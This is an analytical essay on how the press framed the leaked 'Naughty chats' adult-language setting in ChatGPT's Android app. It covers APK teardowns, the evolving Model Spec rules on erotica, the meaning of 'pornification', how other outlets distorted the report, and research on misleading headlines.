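# How the press framed ChatGPT's "Naughty chats" leak: pornification and companion AI

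## What was found in the ChatGPT app, and the plan behind it

"Naughty chats" is the label of an unreleased setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT that would have let users aged 18 and over ask for adult-themed language. The technology news site Android Authority made it public on 26 February 2026 in *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification*, after finding the label and two other lines of text in version 1.2026.055 of the ChatGPT app for Android.

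The find fitted a plan that OpenAI had already announced. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, an option soon called "adult mode". Some journalists read the new text as a sign that the launch was near. Others took it as evidence that OpenAI was letting pornography into a general-purpose product, or that it wanted ChatGPT to serve as a friend or lover. OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The plan still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica published *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

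### APK teardowns

An APK is the file from which an Android phone installs an app. Google's Android Developers guide, *Application fundamentals*, describes it as an archive with everything the app needs to run. Anyone with the file can unpack it. In a teardown, a reporter unpacks a new version of an app and looks for features the company has not announced.

Most of what turns up is text. Programmers usually keep the text of menus and buttons apart from the code that displays it. According to Android Developers' *String resources*, each piece of text (a "string") has its own name in an XML file, a text file with labelled entries, and the app's code uses that name to fetch the string for a screen. This makes translation easier, since a Polish version can have a second file with the same names and Polish text. It also makes secrets hard to keep, because a sentence written for a future screen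 is in the file in plain English even if no user can reach that screen.

9to5Google's *How to*, a guide from a site that publishes many teardowns, explains the procedure. The reporter downloads the APK from a public archive, runs a free program called APK Tool with a single command, and opens the file strings.xml in the resulting folder. Comparing this file with the same one from an older version shows which lines are new. Android Authority printed its ChatGPT strings with a plus sign in front of each, the usual mark for an added line in such a comparison.

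A new string is good evidence that somebody at the company has worked on a feature, but much weaker evidence that the feature will launch. Software companies often ship unfinished features inside finished apps and keep them switched off with a "feature toggle". *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) explains that this technique lets a team change how software behaves without changing its code. The company can later turn the feature on for everybody or for a few testers, but the software newsletter manager.dev quotes a description of such switched-off features as "latent code which may never be turned on".

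In some apps, a reporter can try to turn on a hidden feature as well as read the code. 9to5Google describes changing a stored value from "false" to "true" on a phone whose owner has taken full control of the system. The feature may then appear on the screen, though the guide warns that it may never ship. Android Authority described no such test of Naughty chats. TechBriefly (2026), which covered the story a day later, wrote that the feature was "currently not activatable", a detail Android Authority had not given. Neither outlet reported seeing the setting working.

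Even a working switch in the app would have settled only part of the matter, because the app displays answers that a language model generates on OpenAI's servers. The file on the phone therefore contained OpenAI's description of the setting but no sample of the language users would have got. Code for advertisements in the same app left a similar gap. According to Android Central's *ChatGPT for Android is about to be low-key flooded with ads*, Tibor Blaho found early code for an "ads feature", with carousels to display the advertisements, but whether they would appear in one-on-one chats was still speculation.

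### The three strings

OpenAI itself chose the label "Naughty chats", perhaps only as a working title, so some of the winking tone of the coverage came from the company's own wording.

Android Authority printed a description beneath the label: "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." The restriction "Available to users 18+ only" followed.

The description covers only language, with no mention of pictures, voice, friendship, romance or a lasting persona. The words "when you ask" mean that a user with access to the setting would still have had to request such language in the conversation. The wording leaves open how explicit the language could be, since "spicier" could mean anything from swearing to explicit sexual writing. The strings also don't show whether the setting would have been on or off by default for adults.

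The remaining string is an age notice: "To help keep ChatGPT appropriate for everyone, some settings require age verification." It does not mention Naughty chats or a method of verification, and OpenAI could have shown the same sentence beside any restricted option. Since the description limits Naughty chats to adults, the notice probably applied to it, but the wording does not confirm this.

Everything else about the age check came from the reporter, who acknowledged that "there are no direct clues" but saw "a good chance" that the setting would rely on age prediction, a system OpenAI had recently introduced to estimate from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18. Adults it wrongly classifies as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, as a news report on LexisNexis also described. Neither age prediction nor Persona appears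 in the strings.

The inference was sensible, since OpenAI's executives had twice linked adult content to better age checks, and Android Authority presented it as an inference. But the word "verification" could just as well mean that everyone who wanted the setting would have to prove their age first. That would be stricter than age prediction, which estimates a user's age and doesn't require a selfie from adults it correctly identifies as adults.

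The reporter was less careful about what the setting would do. The reporter wrote that the strings "make clear" that the toggle would remove some of ChatGPT's "language and behavioral guardrails", the rules and filters that keep a chatbot from producing certain content. The part about language is fairly clear from the strings, since a setting that permits spicier language presumably loosens some rule, but the reporter added "behavioral". The reporter also added "erotica", a word that came from Altman's post four months earlier, in the line beneath the headline, where the new code "reveals a path" to it.

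### The plan for an adult mode

OpenAI had been publicly discussing adult content for almost two years. *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, traces the idea to the May 2024 Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer NSFW content ("not safe for work", chiefly sexual material) in "age-appropriate contexts". In a February 2025 update, OpenAI considered a "grown-up mode" but firmly ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

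In a post on X on 14 October 2025, Altman promised this and gave a date. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and less enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company now had new tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. As background, heise's *Adult Mode* cites reports of people in unhealthily close relationships with chatbots and a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who was said to have died by suicide. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, also placed the announcement in the context of the scrutiny OpenAI faced over ChatGPT's effect on its users.

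Altman's post made two separate announcements, and the distinction matters for the later talk of romantic partners. First, he promised that within a few weeks a new version of ChatGPT would have more personality, closer to what people had liked about an older model, GPT-4o. It could "act like a friend", though "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to increase the time people spend with it). This was a change in general style, and Altman attached no age limit to it. Second, he said that in December, once OpenAI had better means of sorting users by age, "we will allow even more, like erotica for verified adults".

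A day after the post, Altman wrote that its mention of erotica had blown up much more than he expected, and that he had meant it as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults", as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* reported. He also said that people would not get adult content unless they asked for it, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). Android Authority noted that the phrase "when you ask" in the app matches that assurance. heise observed that nobody could tell whether "erotica" meant a little flirting or went as far as sexting, or how adults were supposed to verify themselves, and the February strings did not clarify either point.

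OpenAI had not released adult mode by 11 December, when Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters at a briefing about the model GPT-5.2 that she now expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026* (Peters, 2025). OpenAI wanted to improve its age prediction first. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* added that the company was testing the system in a few countries to see whether it could identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

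Android Authority published its report with almost five weeks left in the quarter Simo had named. Anyone who knew her timetable could reasonably see the strings as preparation for a launch, and the reporter also expected that "we won't have to wait too long" to learn more. But the article cites only Altman's October statements and omits Simo's briefing, so its readers did not learn that OpenAI had already missed one date, or that the company had blamed the state of its age checks.

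### Framing

Outlets could agree on all these facts and still tell quite different stories with them. Communication scholars explain such differences through the idea of framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition on which many of them rely; The Conversation describes the article as the most widely cited that the *Journal of Communication* has ever published. To frame, for Entman, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes a certain view of the matter, and Entman divides that work into four functions:

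- defining a problem: what somebody is doing, and at what cost or benefit;
- diagnosing its cause;
- making a moral judgement about those responsible and the effects;
- suggesting a remedy.

Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists presented certain civil wars abroad as problems and blamed them on communist rebels. They condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

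Wording alone can strongly affect people's choices. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Entman adds that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on readers, who bring their own ideas. An analysis of headlines can therefore show how journalists presented Naughty chats, but not what the public came to believe about it.

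A writer can perform several of the four functions in one sentence, or none. TechBriefly comes close to none where it reports that the strings "describe the setting as one that 'lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language'" and limit it to adults. The sentence gives the version number and a quotation, with no culprit and no harm. (TechBriefly's article does not stay so neutral. Soon afterwards it compares the feature with those of rival AI platforms, some of which critics have faulted for weak guardrails, and so hints at a problem.)

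Android Authority put much more into its headline, which said the toggle "is the first step towards its pornification". The headline presents ChatGPT becoming pornographic as the problem, and the toggle, with OpenAI behind it, as the cause. "Pornification" adds a moral judgement, since the word is rarely used as praise. The headline offers no remedy, but Entman does not require a frame to include all four functions. "First step" also predicts more steps. A teardown can show that OpenAI was preparing one setting, but the later steps are the headline writer's guess. The toggle was also hardly the first step, since it followed the Model Spec of 2024 and Altman's post of 2025.

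The same article ends with a standard notice that features predicted from a teardown may never reach the public. The notice is accurate and contradicts the certainty of the headline, but it appears at the very bottom, after the jokes about misuse. Entman lists placement among the ways writers make information more or less salient. He also argues that journalists too rarely see the difference between including scattered facts that contradict a dominant frame and challenging the frame itself.

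## What "pornification" means and whether the word fits

The word "pornification" appears only once in Android Authority's report, in the headline. The reporter does not define it or quote anybody who fears it, so readers have to work out what the worry is. The reporter seems more worried about something else.

The article opens by saying that people have been using AI for their emotional needs and treat bots like ChatGPT "as their friend or worse, a romantic partner". The phrase "or worse" is the article's clearest moral judgement, and it concerns romance. The reporter treats the sexual material more lightly, writing that the feature "could do exactly what you think it will", wondering what "shenanigans" people will come up with, and adding, "surely this feature won't be misused, right? RIGHT?" The joke implies a danger but doesn't specify who would misuse the setting, how, or who would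 suffer. The reporter then immediately notes that the feature may never launch. The article never argues that ChatGPT is turning into pornography.

By 9 March, when the site reported a delay to adult mode, the headline's tone had changed to teasing: *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). People rarely write that way about something they consider a cultural menace, so "pornification" was probably a headline writer's flourish. But anyone who saw only the earlier headline got the word, which already had its own history, without the hedging.

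### Where the word comes from

Writers on culture were using the terms "pornification" and "pornographication" long before chatbots could write love scenes. Tyler and Quek (2016), in *Conceptualizing Pornographication*, treat both as names for the mainstreaming of pornography. They describe a growing academic literature on how people consume more pornography and pornographic imagery, and come to see both as normal. Imagery is listed separately because an advertisement or a music video can borrow the look of pornography without being pornography. Feona Attwood's review of the field, *Sexed up* (2006), places the subject within a wider debate about "sexualized culture", alongside questions of taste, intimacy and sexual citizenship.

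Pamela Paul's *Pornified* (2005) was a journalist's book for general readers, while *Pornification* (2007) was an academic collection edited by Susanna Paasonen, Kaarina Nikunen and Laura Saarenmaa. In *Pornographication*, Smith (2010) quotes the collection's definition of its subject, which is roughly the interplay of new technology, changing styles of representation and the public visibility of sexual cultures. That definition is neutral, so a scholar could use it to study a chatbot's adult setting without deciding beforehand that the setting was bad. Smith praises the collection as careful and says Paul took less trouble to explain the basis for her arguments.

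Smith objects to how the word was used afterwards. While preparing a class, she searched Google for both terms and got 28,700 hits for "pornification" and 7,450 for the longer one. She found pages on the pornification of teen life, of politics and of Britain. Many were Christian, and others came from feminists, activists, newspapers, bloggers of the left and the right, and people writing to government agencies. In the pages that caught her eye, the writers all believed they had spotted something new, "unstoppable and unregulated".

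She objects that people had begun to use the terms as both descriptions and explanations. Saying that Britain has been pornified seems to report a fact and give its cause, but it obscures the particular history of the film, advert or fashion in question, as well as the politics of the person complaining. Smith also argues that the terms are so tied to the language "of concern and regulation" that they limit which explanations people will consider. Tyler and Quek also complain that the terms are vague, but they do so as feminists who want a better tool for analysing the trend.

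Android Authority's usage is odd even by these loose standards, because its headline concerns one switch in one app, while the scholars were writing about a whole culture changing over years through many products and habits. Smith's objection still applies, though, because "pornification" could cover written erotica for adults, sexual pictures, faked nudes of real people, and chatbots that users fall in love with. These have different victims (written erotica may have none) and call for different remedies.

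The headline would be right only if the content behind the toggle were pornographic, if it changed ChatGPT as a whole, and if pornification started with this toggle. The last claim is the easiest to check, because OpenAI has published its rules on sexual content since 2024.

### The steps before the toggle

The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) contained a rule headed "Don't respond with NSFW content". It covered anything out of place in a professional conversation, which OpenAI said might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed it as one of six rules, alongside obeying the law and withholding dangerous information. One of the spec's examples was a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The recommended reply was a one-line refusal, as NPR reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how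 to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024), republished by Michigan Public.

Journalists noticed at once that OpenAI was also thinking of relaxing the rule for adults. Brown (2024), in *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*, collected headlines saying that OpenAI was considering "AI-generated pornography" (The Guardian) and exploring how to "Responsibly Generate AI Porn" (Wired). So the press was already calling OpenAI's plans pornography 21 months before anybody found the Naughty chats strings.

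In February, OpenAI (2025) replaced the NSFW rule with a narrower one, "Don't respond with erotica or gore". It made exceptions for scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts where such content is appropriate. ChatGPT could now refuse to write the train story or write a version with plenty of sexual tension and no explicit detail, but an explicit version was still a violation. OpenAI also said it was exploring "how to let" people generate erotica and gore where their age made that appropriate, whereas in 2024 it had been exploring "whether" it could provide such content. The change suggests that the company had largely decided to allow such content in principle a year before the strings turned up.

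OpenAI had not launched an adult mode, though some accounts say it had. A machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship* (2025), says that OpenAI "has introduced an 'adult mode'" that allows explicit sexual content when the user supplies context. The exceptions in the rule give this claim some basis, and the entry mentions users who had already shared erotic scenes online. But OpenAI had said only that it was exploring a "grown-up mode", which The Decoder's title, *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, reflects accurately. OpenAI's own example also ruled out writing an explicit story simply because a user asked for one.

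Thirteen days after Altman's October post about erotica, OpenAI (2025) published another version that kept the ban on erotica. ChatGPT was now supposed to answer the train request by explaining that it could not write explicit content and offering a story "that's non-graphic but still steamy". The more important change since February was to the rule's rank.

OpenAI sorts its rules by who may override them. In February, the erotica rule and the rule against explaining how to make dangerous weapons were both at the "Platform" level. By October, OpenAI had put the weapons rule at "Root", where nothing can override it, along with the ban on sexual content involving minors. The erotica rule was one level lower, at "System". Users and outside developers cannot change a system-level rule, but OpenAI can, by adding an instruction to the conversation. The company said it might want to vary such rules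 with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)".

This is roughly the arrangement an 18+ toggle would need, because OpenAI could lift the ban for verified adults who had switched the setting on and keep it for everyone else. The ranking does not prove that OpenAI had Naughty chats in mind, since OpenAI gave the rule about complying with local laws the same rank. But by the end of October 2025, OpenAI had narrowed its ban, given itself a way to vary the ban by age, and promised erotica by a specific month.

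"First step" might be defensible as a claim about the app alone, since the strings were an early visible trace of the plan, but it was nearly two years late as a claim about OpenAI's direction. The further steps it implied have not followed either. A Crítica reported in September 2026 that people who asked ChatGPT for erotic content were still running into its restrictions. The headline writer could not have known that in February, although the notice at the foot of the article allowed for the possibility.

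### Smut and pornography

The Model Spec also helps clarify how far the "spicier, adult-themed language" in the strings was meant to go. Under the October rules, ChatGPT could already swear for a user who wanted it to talk like a realistic pirate, and it could write a steamy story that stopped short of explicit detail. An adults-only setting would have added little unless it allowed more. OpenAI admits that its released models do not fully follow the Spec, so the setting might have made ChatGPT do what the rules already permitted. But it is more likely that the reporter guessed right and Naughty chats was meant to include explicit erotica.

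Whether that counts as pornography depends partly on the medium. In March, after Android Authority's article, The Wall Street Journal reported that adult mode would be limited to text. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, users would be able to have lewd conversations but not generate explicit images, audio or video. Engadget and Weatherbed (2026), in *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, both paraphrase an OpenAI spokesperson as describing the result as smut rather than pornography. The picture caption in Weatherbed's article reads, "So when exactly is smut considered porn?"

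Pornography is much older than photography. In *Pornography*, an essay on the history of the concept, Alliston recalls that Rousseau "read with one hand" and argues that the printed matter of the past has enough in common with what circulates online today to belong to one history. On this view, a sufficiently explicit story is pornography, even if a spokesperson calls it something else. OpenAI's own ban on erotica also covered text, along with audio and visual content.

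The spokesperson also had reasons to prefer "smut". Weatherbed points out that Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica, so keeping to text may spare the company some trouble. Before the text-only limit came out, the lawyer James Clark had warned in *Legal Risks of OpenAI's Move into Adult Content* (2025) that erotica could bring ChatGPT under the Act's rules for providers of pornography. OpenAI had resisted the word since 2024, when a spokesperson told reporters that it had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, answered more frankly when NPR asked whether users might one day make images that people would call porn. "Depends on your definition of porn," she said, and ruled out only deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people.

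Even so, the limit to text affects the possible harm as well as the choice of word. When OpenAI first raised the subject in 2024, the alarm was largely about pictures. NPR's report focused on faked nudes of Taylor Swift and on "nudify" apps, which teenagers were using to undress classmates in photographs. Tiffany Li, a law professor who has studied deepfakes, told NPR that written abuse can also do harm, for instance in a romance scam, but that it is "not as direct or as invasive". A ChatGPT feature limited to explicit text cannot produce fake photographs. That fear applies better to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, since Weatherbed reports Musk saying that its image and video generator may make anything "allowed in an R-rated movie".

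The limit may not have been firm. Weatherbed describes it as the plan "at launch", and Jang had suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might extend the same freedom to images and video, so long as nobody broke the law or abused anyone. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child abuse, which hardly anybody would excuse as smut.

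The word "pornographic" is defensible if it means sexually explicit writing, but it probably misleads most readers by making them think of pictures and film. Android Authority's reporter could not have known about the Journal's story, but the string found in February already mentioned only language.

### One setting in a general-purpose product

The headline's "its" refers to ChatGPT, but the words "when you ask" in the strings don't fit the headline well. A user who never asked would presumably have kept using the same ChatGPT as before. Of the two changes Altman promised in October, only the warmer personality was meant for everybody, and it wouldn't count as pornification.

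The better argument for the word is about where the erotica would appear. Someone who wants pornography usually has to go to a site or shop that sells it. People use ChatGPT to plan meals and draft emails, and it had 800 million weekly visitors when Olson (2025) attacked the plan in *OpenAI's Porn Pivot Is Problematic*. Adding explicit content to ChatGPT would put it one setting away from homework help. That is quite close to what scholars mean by mainstreaming, whether the content is text or film. The argument also applies to users who left the setting off, because they too would learn that an ordinary assistant produces explicit content. A month before the leak, Clarke (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics* that OpenAI had not explained how it would separate the sexual content from standard use.

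It is less clear how much normalising was left for OpenAI to do. Euronews' *How sexy should AI be?* (2025), an Associated Press report, noted that the company would not be the first to try to profit from sexualised AI. 404 Media wrote that "People have always used technology for horny ends", and OpenAI may have been late to realise this, or the first of the AI giants to admit it. ChatGPT might have stayed an assistant with an adult option, much as a hotel that offers adult films is still a hotel, or it might have become known mainly for that option. The outcome would have depended on how prominently OpenAI displayed the option and how many people switched it on, which cannot be determined from three lines of interface text.

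Normalisation is not necessarily bad, either. In 2024, NPR asked Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, about the idea of OpenAI providing porn. DiResta acknowledged serious risks but thought it "better them offering legal porn with safety in mind" than people getting it from open-source models without such care. That position is hard to state using the word "pornification", even though DiResta was content to call the material porn, because hardly anybody uses "pornification" for a change they can accept.

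### Other words for the same plan

Other journalists used different terms. The Associated Press wrote of "kinkier conversations". Olson's headline used "Porn Pivot" four months before Android Authority's headline, and her column called the product a "sex bot". Vice's *ChatGPT Is About to Become a Smut Factory* switches to "porn machine" in its opening paragraph, so the writer evidently did not draw the kind of distinction between smut and porn that OpenAI's spokesperson later relied on.

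Two outlets used a milder word in the headline than in the text. NPR used "erotica" in its headline and "AI-generated porn" in its first sentence. The Observer printed Clarke's article on 25 January 2026 with "erotica rollout" in the headline, and in the text Clarke explained erotica as "what most people call porn". Android Authority put its strongest word in the headline and used "adult-themed" in the text. The Observer's order seems fairer because many people read only headlines, and readers who reach the harsher word also get the reasons for it.

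An "erotica rollout" is also easier to check than "pornification", because a rollout either happens or does not, and this one did not. Pornification is a process with no stated end, so a believer could count any later sexual feature as proof and any delay as a pause. A headline such as "ChatGPT may let adults ask for erotica" would have drawn fewer readers, but those who clicked could have checked it against the strings.

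The word also draws attention away from what many critics of the plan feared. The online magazine DESIblitz quotes one who said "This is not about porn" and was afraid of children forming "relationships" with a chatbot. When OpenAI compared its age limits to film ratings, Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, objected in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *ChatGPT Will Soon Allow Adults to Generate Erotica* that the comparison "downplays both the nature and the extent of the problems". Calling the plan pornification makes much the same comparison, but with pornographic films. A film is the same for everyone who watches it, whereas a chatbot replies to one particular person, and may do so every night.

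The headline is therefore at odds with the reporter's own phrase "or worse, a romantic partner". The news that adult mode would produce only text could reasonably calm a reader alarmed by "pornification", but not one worried about romance, because people have been falling in love by letter for centuries.

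## How other outlets retold the report

Within two days of Android Authority's report, at least six other sites had published their own versions. The technology site Dataconomy ran Çıtak's (2026) *ChatGPT's adult mode to be called "Naughty Chats"*, and TechBriefly, NewsBytes and UNILAD Tech also covered the story. The site gentic.news published an AI-written article, *ChatGPT's Android App Hints at Future 'Naughty Chats' Feature* (2026). In *Want to chat with ChatGPT about more "playful" topics?*, published on the English edition of the Taiwanese site King of Computer Media, Claire (2026) asked whether such chats were on their way.

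Six articles are far too few to show how the press as a whole treated the leak, and because most of them rely on Android Authority's report, their agreement confirms very little. They are more useful for seeing what happens to a story when outlets repeat it, since the original is available for comparison. The table compares four of the retellings with the original.

| Outlet or writer | Headline | Certainty | Source named | Teardown caveat | Tone |
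|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | "ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification" | High in the headline, lower in the text | Its own teardown | Kept, at the very end | Critical, joking |
| Çıtak | "ChatGPT's adult mode to be called 'Naughty Chats'" | High | Android Authority | Replaced by "in development" | Neutral |
| TechBriefly | The page's address has "to launch" | High | Android Authority | Replaced by "in development" | Mostly neutral |
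| gentic.news | "ChatGPT's Android App Hints at Future 'Naughty Chats' Feature" | Low | An X user, @kimmonismus | Kept | Mostly neutral |
| Claire | "Want to chat with ChatGPT about more 'playful' topics? That might actually become possible" | Low in the headline, higher in the text | "Someone" | Dropped | Curious, a little uneasy |

NewsBytes also kept the caveat and stayed neutral, so a short rewrite doesn't have to lose it.

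### Where the versions came from

Claire names no source for the discovery, but its article and Android Authority's report open with the same rather unusual example, AI helping people choose perfumes. The report was therefore almost certainly Claire's source, directly or through another article.

TechBriefly credited Android Authority but seems to have got its owner wrong. It describes Ziff Davis, a publisher that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April 2025, as Android Authority's parent company. In the next sentence, it calls Ziff Davis the parent company of PCMag, which it had not mentioned before. Publishers often disclose such lawsuits in their own stories about the company they are suing. TechBriefly most likely worked from a PCMag article and attached PCMag's disclosure to the wrong publication.

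Çıtak and TechBriefly also both use the phrase "erotica-friendly mode", which Android Authority never used. Both may therefore have worked from someone else's rewrite of the report, which would help explain why they depart from the original in similar places.

### How guesses became facts

The description of the age check changed most. Android Authority had presented the use of age prediction as a guess, but Çıtak wrote that OpenAI was "implementing an age-verification tool to gate access to the new mode". After describing the selfie check for users the system had not recognised as adults, Çıtak added, "This process is required to access the adult-themed features." The original suggested that most adults would get access without sending anything, but Dataconomy's readers could easily conclude that everyone would have to send a photograph.

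TechBriefly wrote that the code "confirms that age verification would be mandatory" for Naughty chats. That may be true, but the strings don't establish it. Claire described the use of age prediction as "widely speculated", but as far as the article shows, the speculation came from one reporter at Android Authority.

Dataconomy described the feature in its subheading as "strictly opt-in and disabled by default", but the strings do not show the default. OpenAI could have turned the setting on for every verified adult and still kept to the words "when you ask", since users would still have had to request the language.

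The mistake probably came from Altman's similar assurance in October 2025. Çıtak wrote that Altman "confirmed" that the mode would not be activated without a specific request, and TechBriefly attributed the same statement to OpenAI. "Confirmed" implies that Altman was responding to the leak, but he had been replying to a user four months earlier, about what ChatGPT would write and not about whether a setting was on or off. TechBriefly did, however, quote the original remark and date it to 2025.

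Dataconomy's headline also presents "Naughty chats" as the settled name for the whole adult mode, though it may have been only one of several adult settings. The plural in "some settings require age verification" leaves room for others. When Android Authority looked back at its own find in March, it wrote that it had "found evidence" that such a feature was in the works for adult mode. That claim is about as much as the strings support, and it is short enough for a headline.

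### What happened to the caveat

Android Authority's closing notice warned that the feature might never be released, and so far it has not been. Çıtak and TechBriefly replaced that notice with statements that the feature was in development and that nobody could activate it yet. Çıtak added that OpenAI had not officially announced it, and TechBriefly that there was no timeline for a release. These caveats mostly imply that readers will have to wait for the feature, not that it might never come.

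Çıtak also credited Android Authority with the detail about activation, which its article does not contain.

Claire went further than either of them, turning Android Authority's expectation to "learn more" before long into a prediction that "it shouldn't be too long before we actually see" the feature. The prediction is still on the page, which is marked as updated on 5 August 2026, more than four months after OpenAI shelved adult mode.

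### The machine-written version

The gentic.news article was more careful than most of the human-written ones but got more of the basic facts wrong, which makes it the hardest to grade. It said that the strings did not guarantee a release and that readers should treat the discovery as a sign of a possible direction, "not an imminent product change". On the question that mattered most to users, this was better advice than Dataconomy's headline.

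But it gave the app version as 1.2024.171, while Android Authority gave 1.2026.055. The middle number appears to be the year. If so, the article placed the strings in a 2024 version, well before Altman promised erotica, yet it called that version the latest update. It credited the discovery to "developer and researcher @kimmonismus" and didn't mention Android Authority. The person behind that account may well have posted about the strings, but the article gives no evidence that they found them first.

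It also mistook the strings for developers' labels "not meant to be seen by end-users in the final product", but the words "when you ask" show that they were written for users. It presented the find as OpenAI's response to requests from users and pressure from competitors, without mentioning Altman's announcement in October.

The page is labeled "AI-Generated". According to a note at the bottom, gentic.news produced the text from "multiple verified sources", checked it against a database of more than 4,300 entities, and had a named editor. The wrong version number still got through, though anyone could have found the error in a minute by checking Android Authority's report. The damage was probably small, since the page's counter showed 130 views. Still, another site or AI system could repeat the wrong version number and credit the wrong discoverer, and the claim of fact-checking would make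 that more likely.

### Whose fears?

UNILAD Tech changed the story differently, by presenting one headline writer's word as a fear that other people held. It wrote of "fears about the 'pornification'" of ChatGPT without naming anyone who had them.

UNILAD Tech could have named critics of adult mode, some of whom had been objecting since October. Readers can't question an unattributed fear or find out whether it comes from a child psychologist, a rival company or nobody in particular.

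UNILAD Tech quoted four Reddit comments as public reaction, some hostile to the feature and some favourable. Printing both kinds was fairer than printing only the angry ones, but four comments can't show what people thought. Reddit users who comment on a ChatGPT story are unlikely to resemble ChatGPT's users as a whole, and those with strong or funny opinions are more likely to write. A journalist then picks the comments that read well. Choosing two from each side would make opinion look evenly divided even if one side had ten times as many comments in the thread.

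Even without these problems, four users would be too few to estimate the share of all users in favour. If two of four randomly chosen users were in favour, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that share would run from about 7 to about 93 per cent.

DreamGen, an AI role-play company, read far more comments about OpenAI's plans. It says on its blog that it went through hundreds, and that the vast majority showed "only a very mild interest" in the erotic side. This gives some reason to doubt that the loudest reactions were typical. But the company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its larger sample still includes only people who chose to comment.

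### What misleading headlines do to readers

Headlines matter partly because so many people read nothing else. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of whether training helps people spot clickbait, cites a figure of only 40 per cent for news readers who go past the headline. Those who do are the more interesting cases, because they see the qualifications that the headline left out.

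Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were misleading but not false. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 per cent in the past year but fallen by 10 per cent over the decade. Some students saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and others saw "Number of burglaries going up". They then took a surprise quiz. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students took part, and those with the misleading headline got 46 per cent of the answers right, against 58 per cent for the others.

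*How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (Konnikova, 2014) reports that the students still predicted a fall in burglaries the following year, whichever headline they had seen. Headlines on opinion pieces had the opposite effect, distorting students' judgement but not harming their memory. Students who read a piece on genetically modified food under a headline about its health risks predicted far higher public-health costs than the evidence in the article justified. Android Authority's report mixes fact and opinion, surrounding a factual account of three strings with jokes and disapproval, so its headline could have either effect.

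Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane ran a larger test in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. They gave American adults a headline that was accurate, exaggerated or phrased as a question, either alone or with the full article. Their first experiment had 629 participants and used a magazine story headed "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", though the research had found only a modest increase in risk. Reading the article greatly improved scores on a three-question test of its facts among people who saw the accurate headline, but made almost no difference among those who saw the exaggerated one.

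The second experiment had 1,674 participants and used stories about air pollution, HIV and personality. This time, reading the article helped everyone. The exaggerated headline still lowered scores among those who read the full article, but only by about a fifth of a question on a three-question test. Reading the article affected scores more than the headline did, so a reader who finished Android Authority's article was probably much better informed than one who saw only "pornification".

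A headline's tone may mislead readers less than exaggeration does. In *Framing the News*, Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026) gave 116 students the same article on censorship under a positive, negative or neutral headline. The negative headline used the phrase "slaughter of rights". They found no difference in how interesting, informative or biased the students thought the article was, or in their willingness to share it. In a second study, with 143 students, they found one effect on comprehension, in an unexpected direction, but it disappeared when they repeated the test with 191 people. The evidence is weak because most students in the first study didn't rate the headline's tone as intended. But it suggests that "first step", which makes a claim about the future, may have misled readers more than the disapproval in "pornification".

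Readers may also distrust a lurid headline at first and believe it later. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues on health headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!" In the first, 503 people rated these headlines as less believable than plain versions. When the same people rated them again 54 days later, without the opening word, their belief had risen. The same happened after two weeks in the other experiments, even among people who had read a full article. The participants were Chinese and the claims were true, so the result may not apply to an American technology site's guess about an app.

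These experiments on full articles depend on the article containing better information than its headline. That was true of Android Authority's report, which had a notice at the end. It was much less true of Çıtak's, which didn't mention that the feature might never appear.

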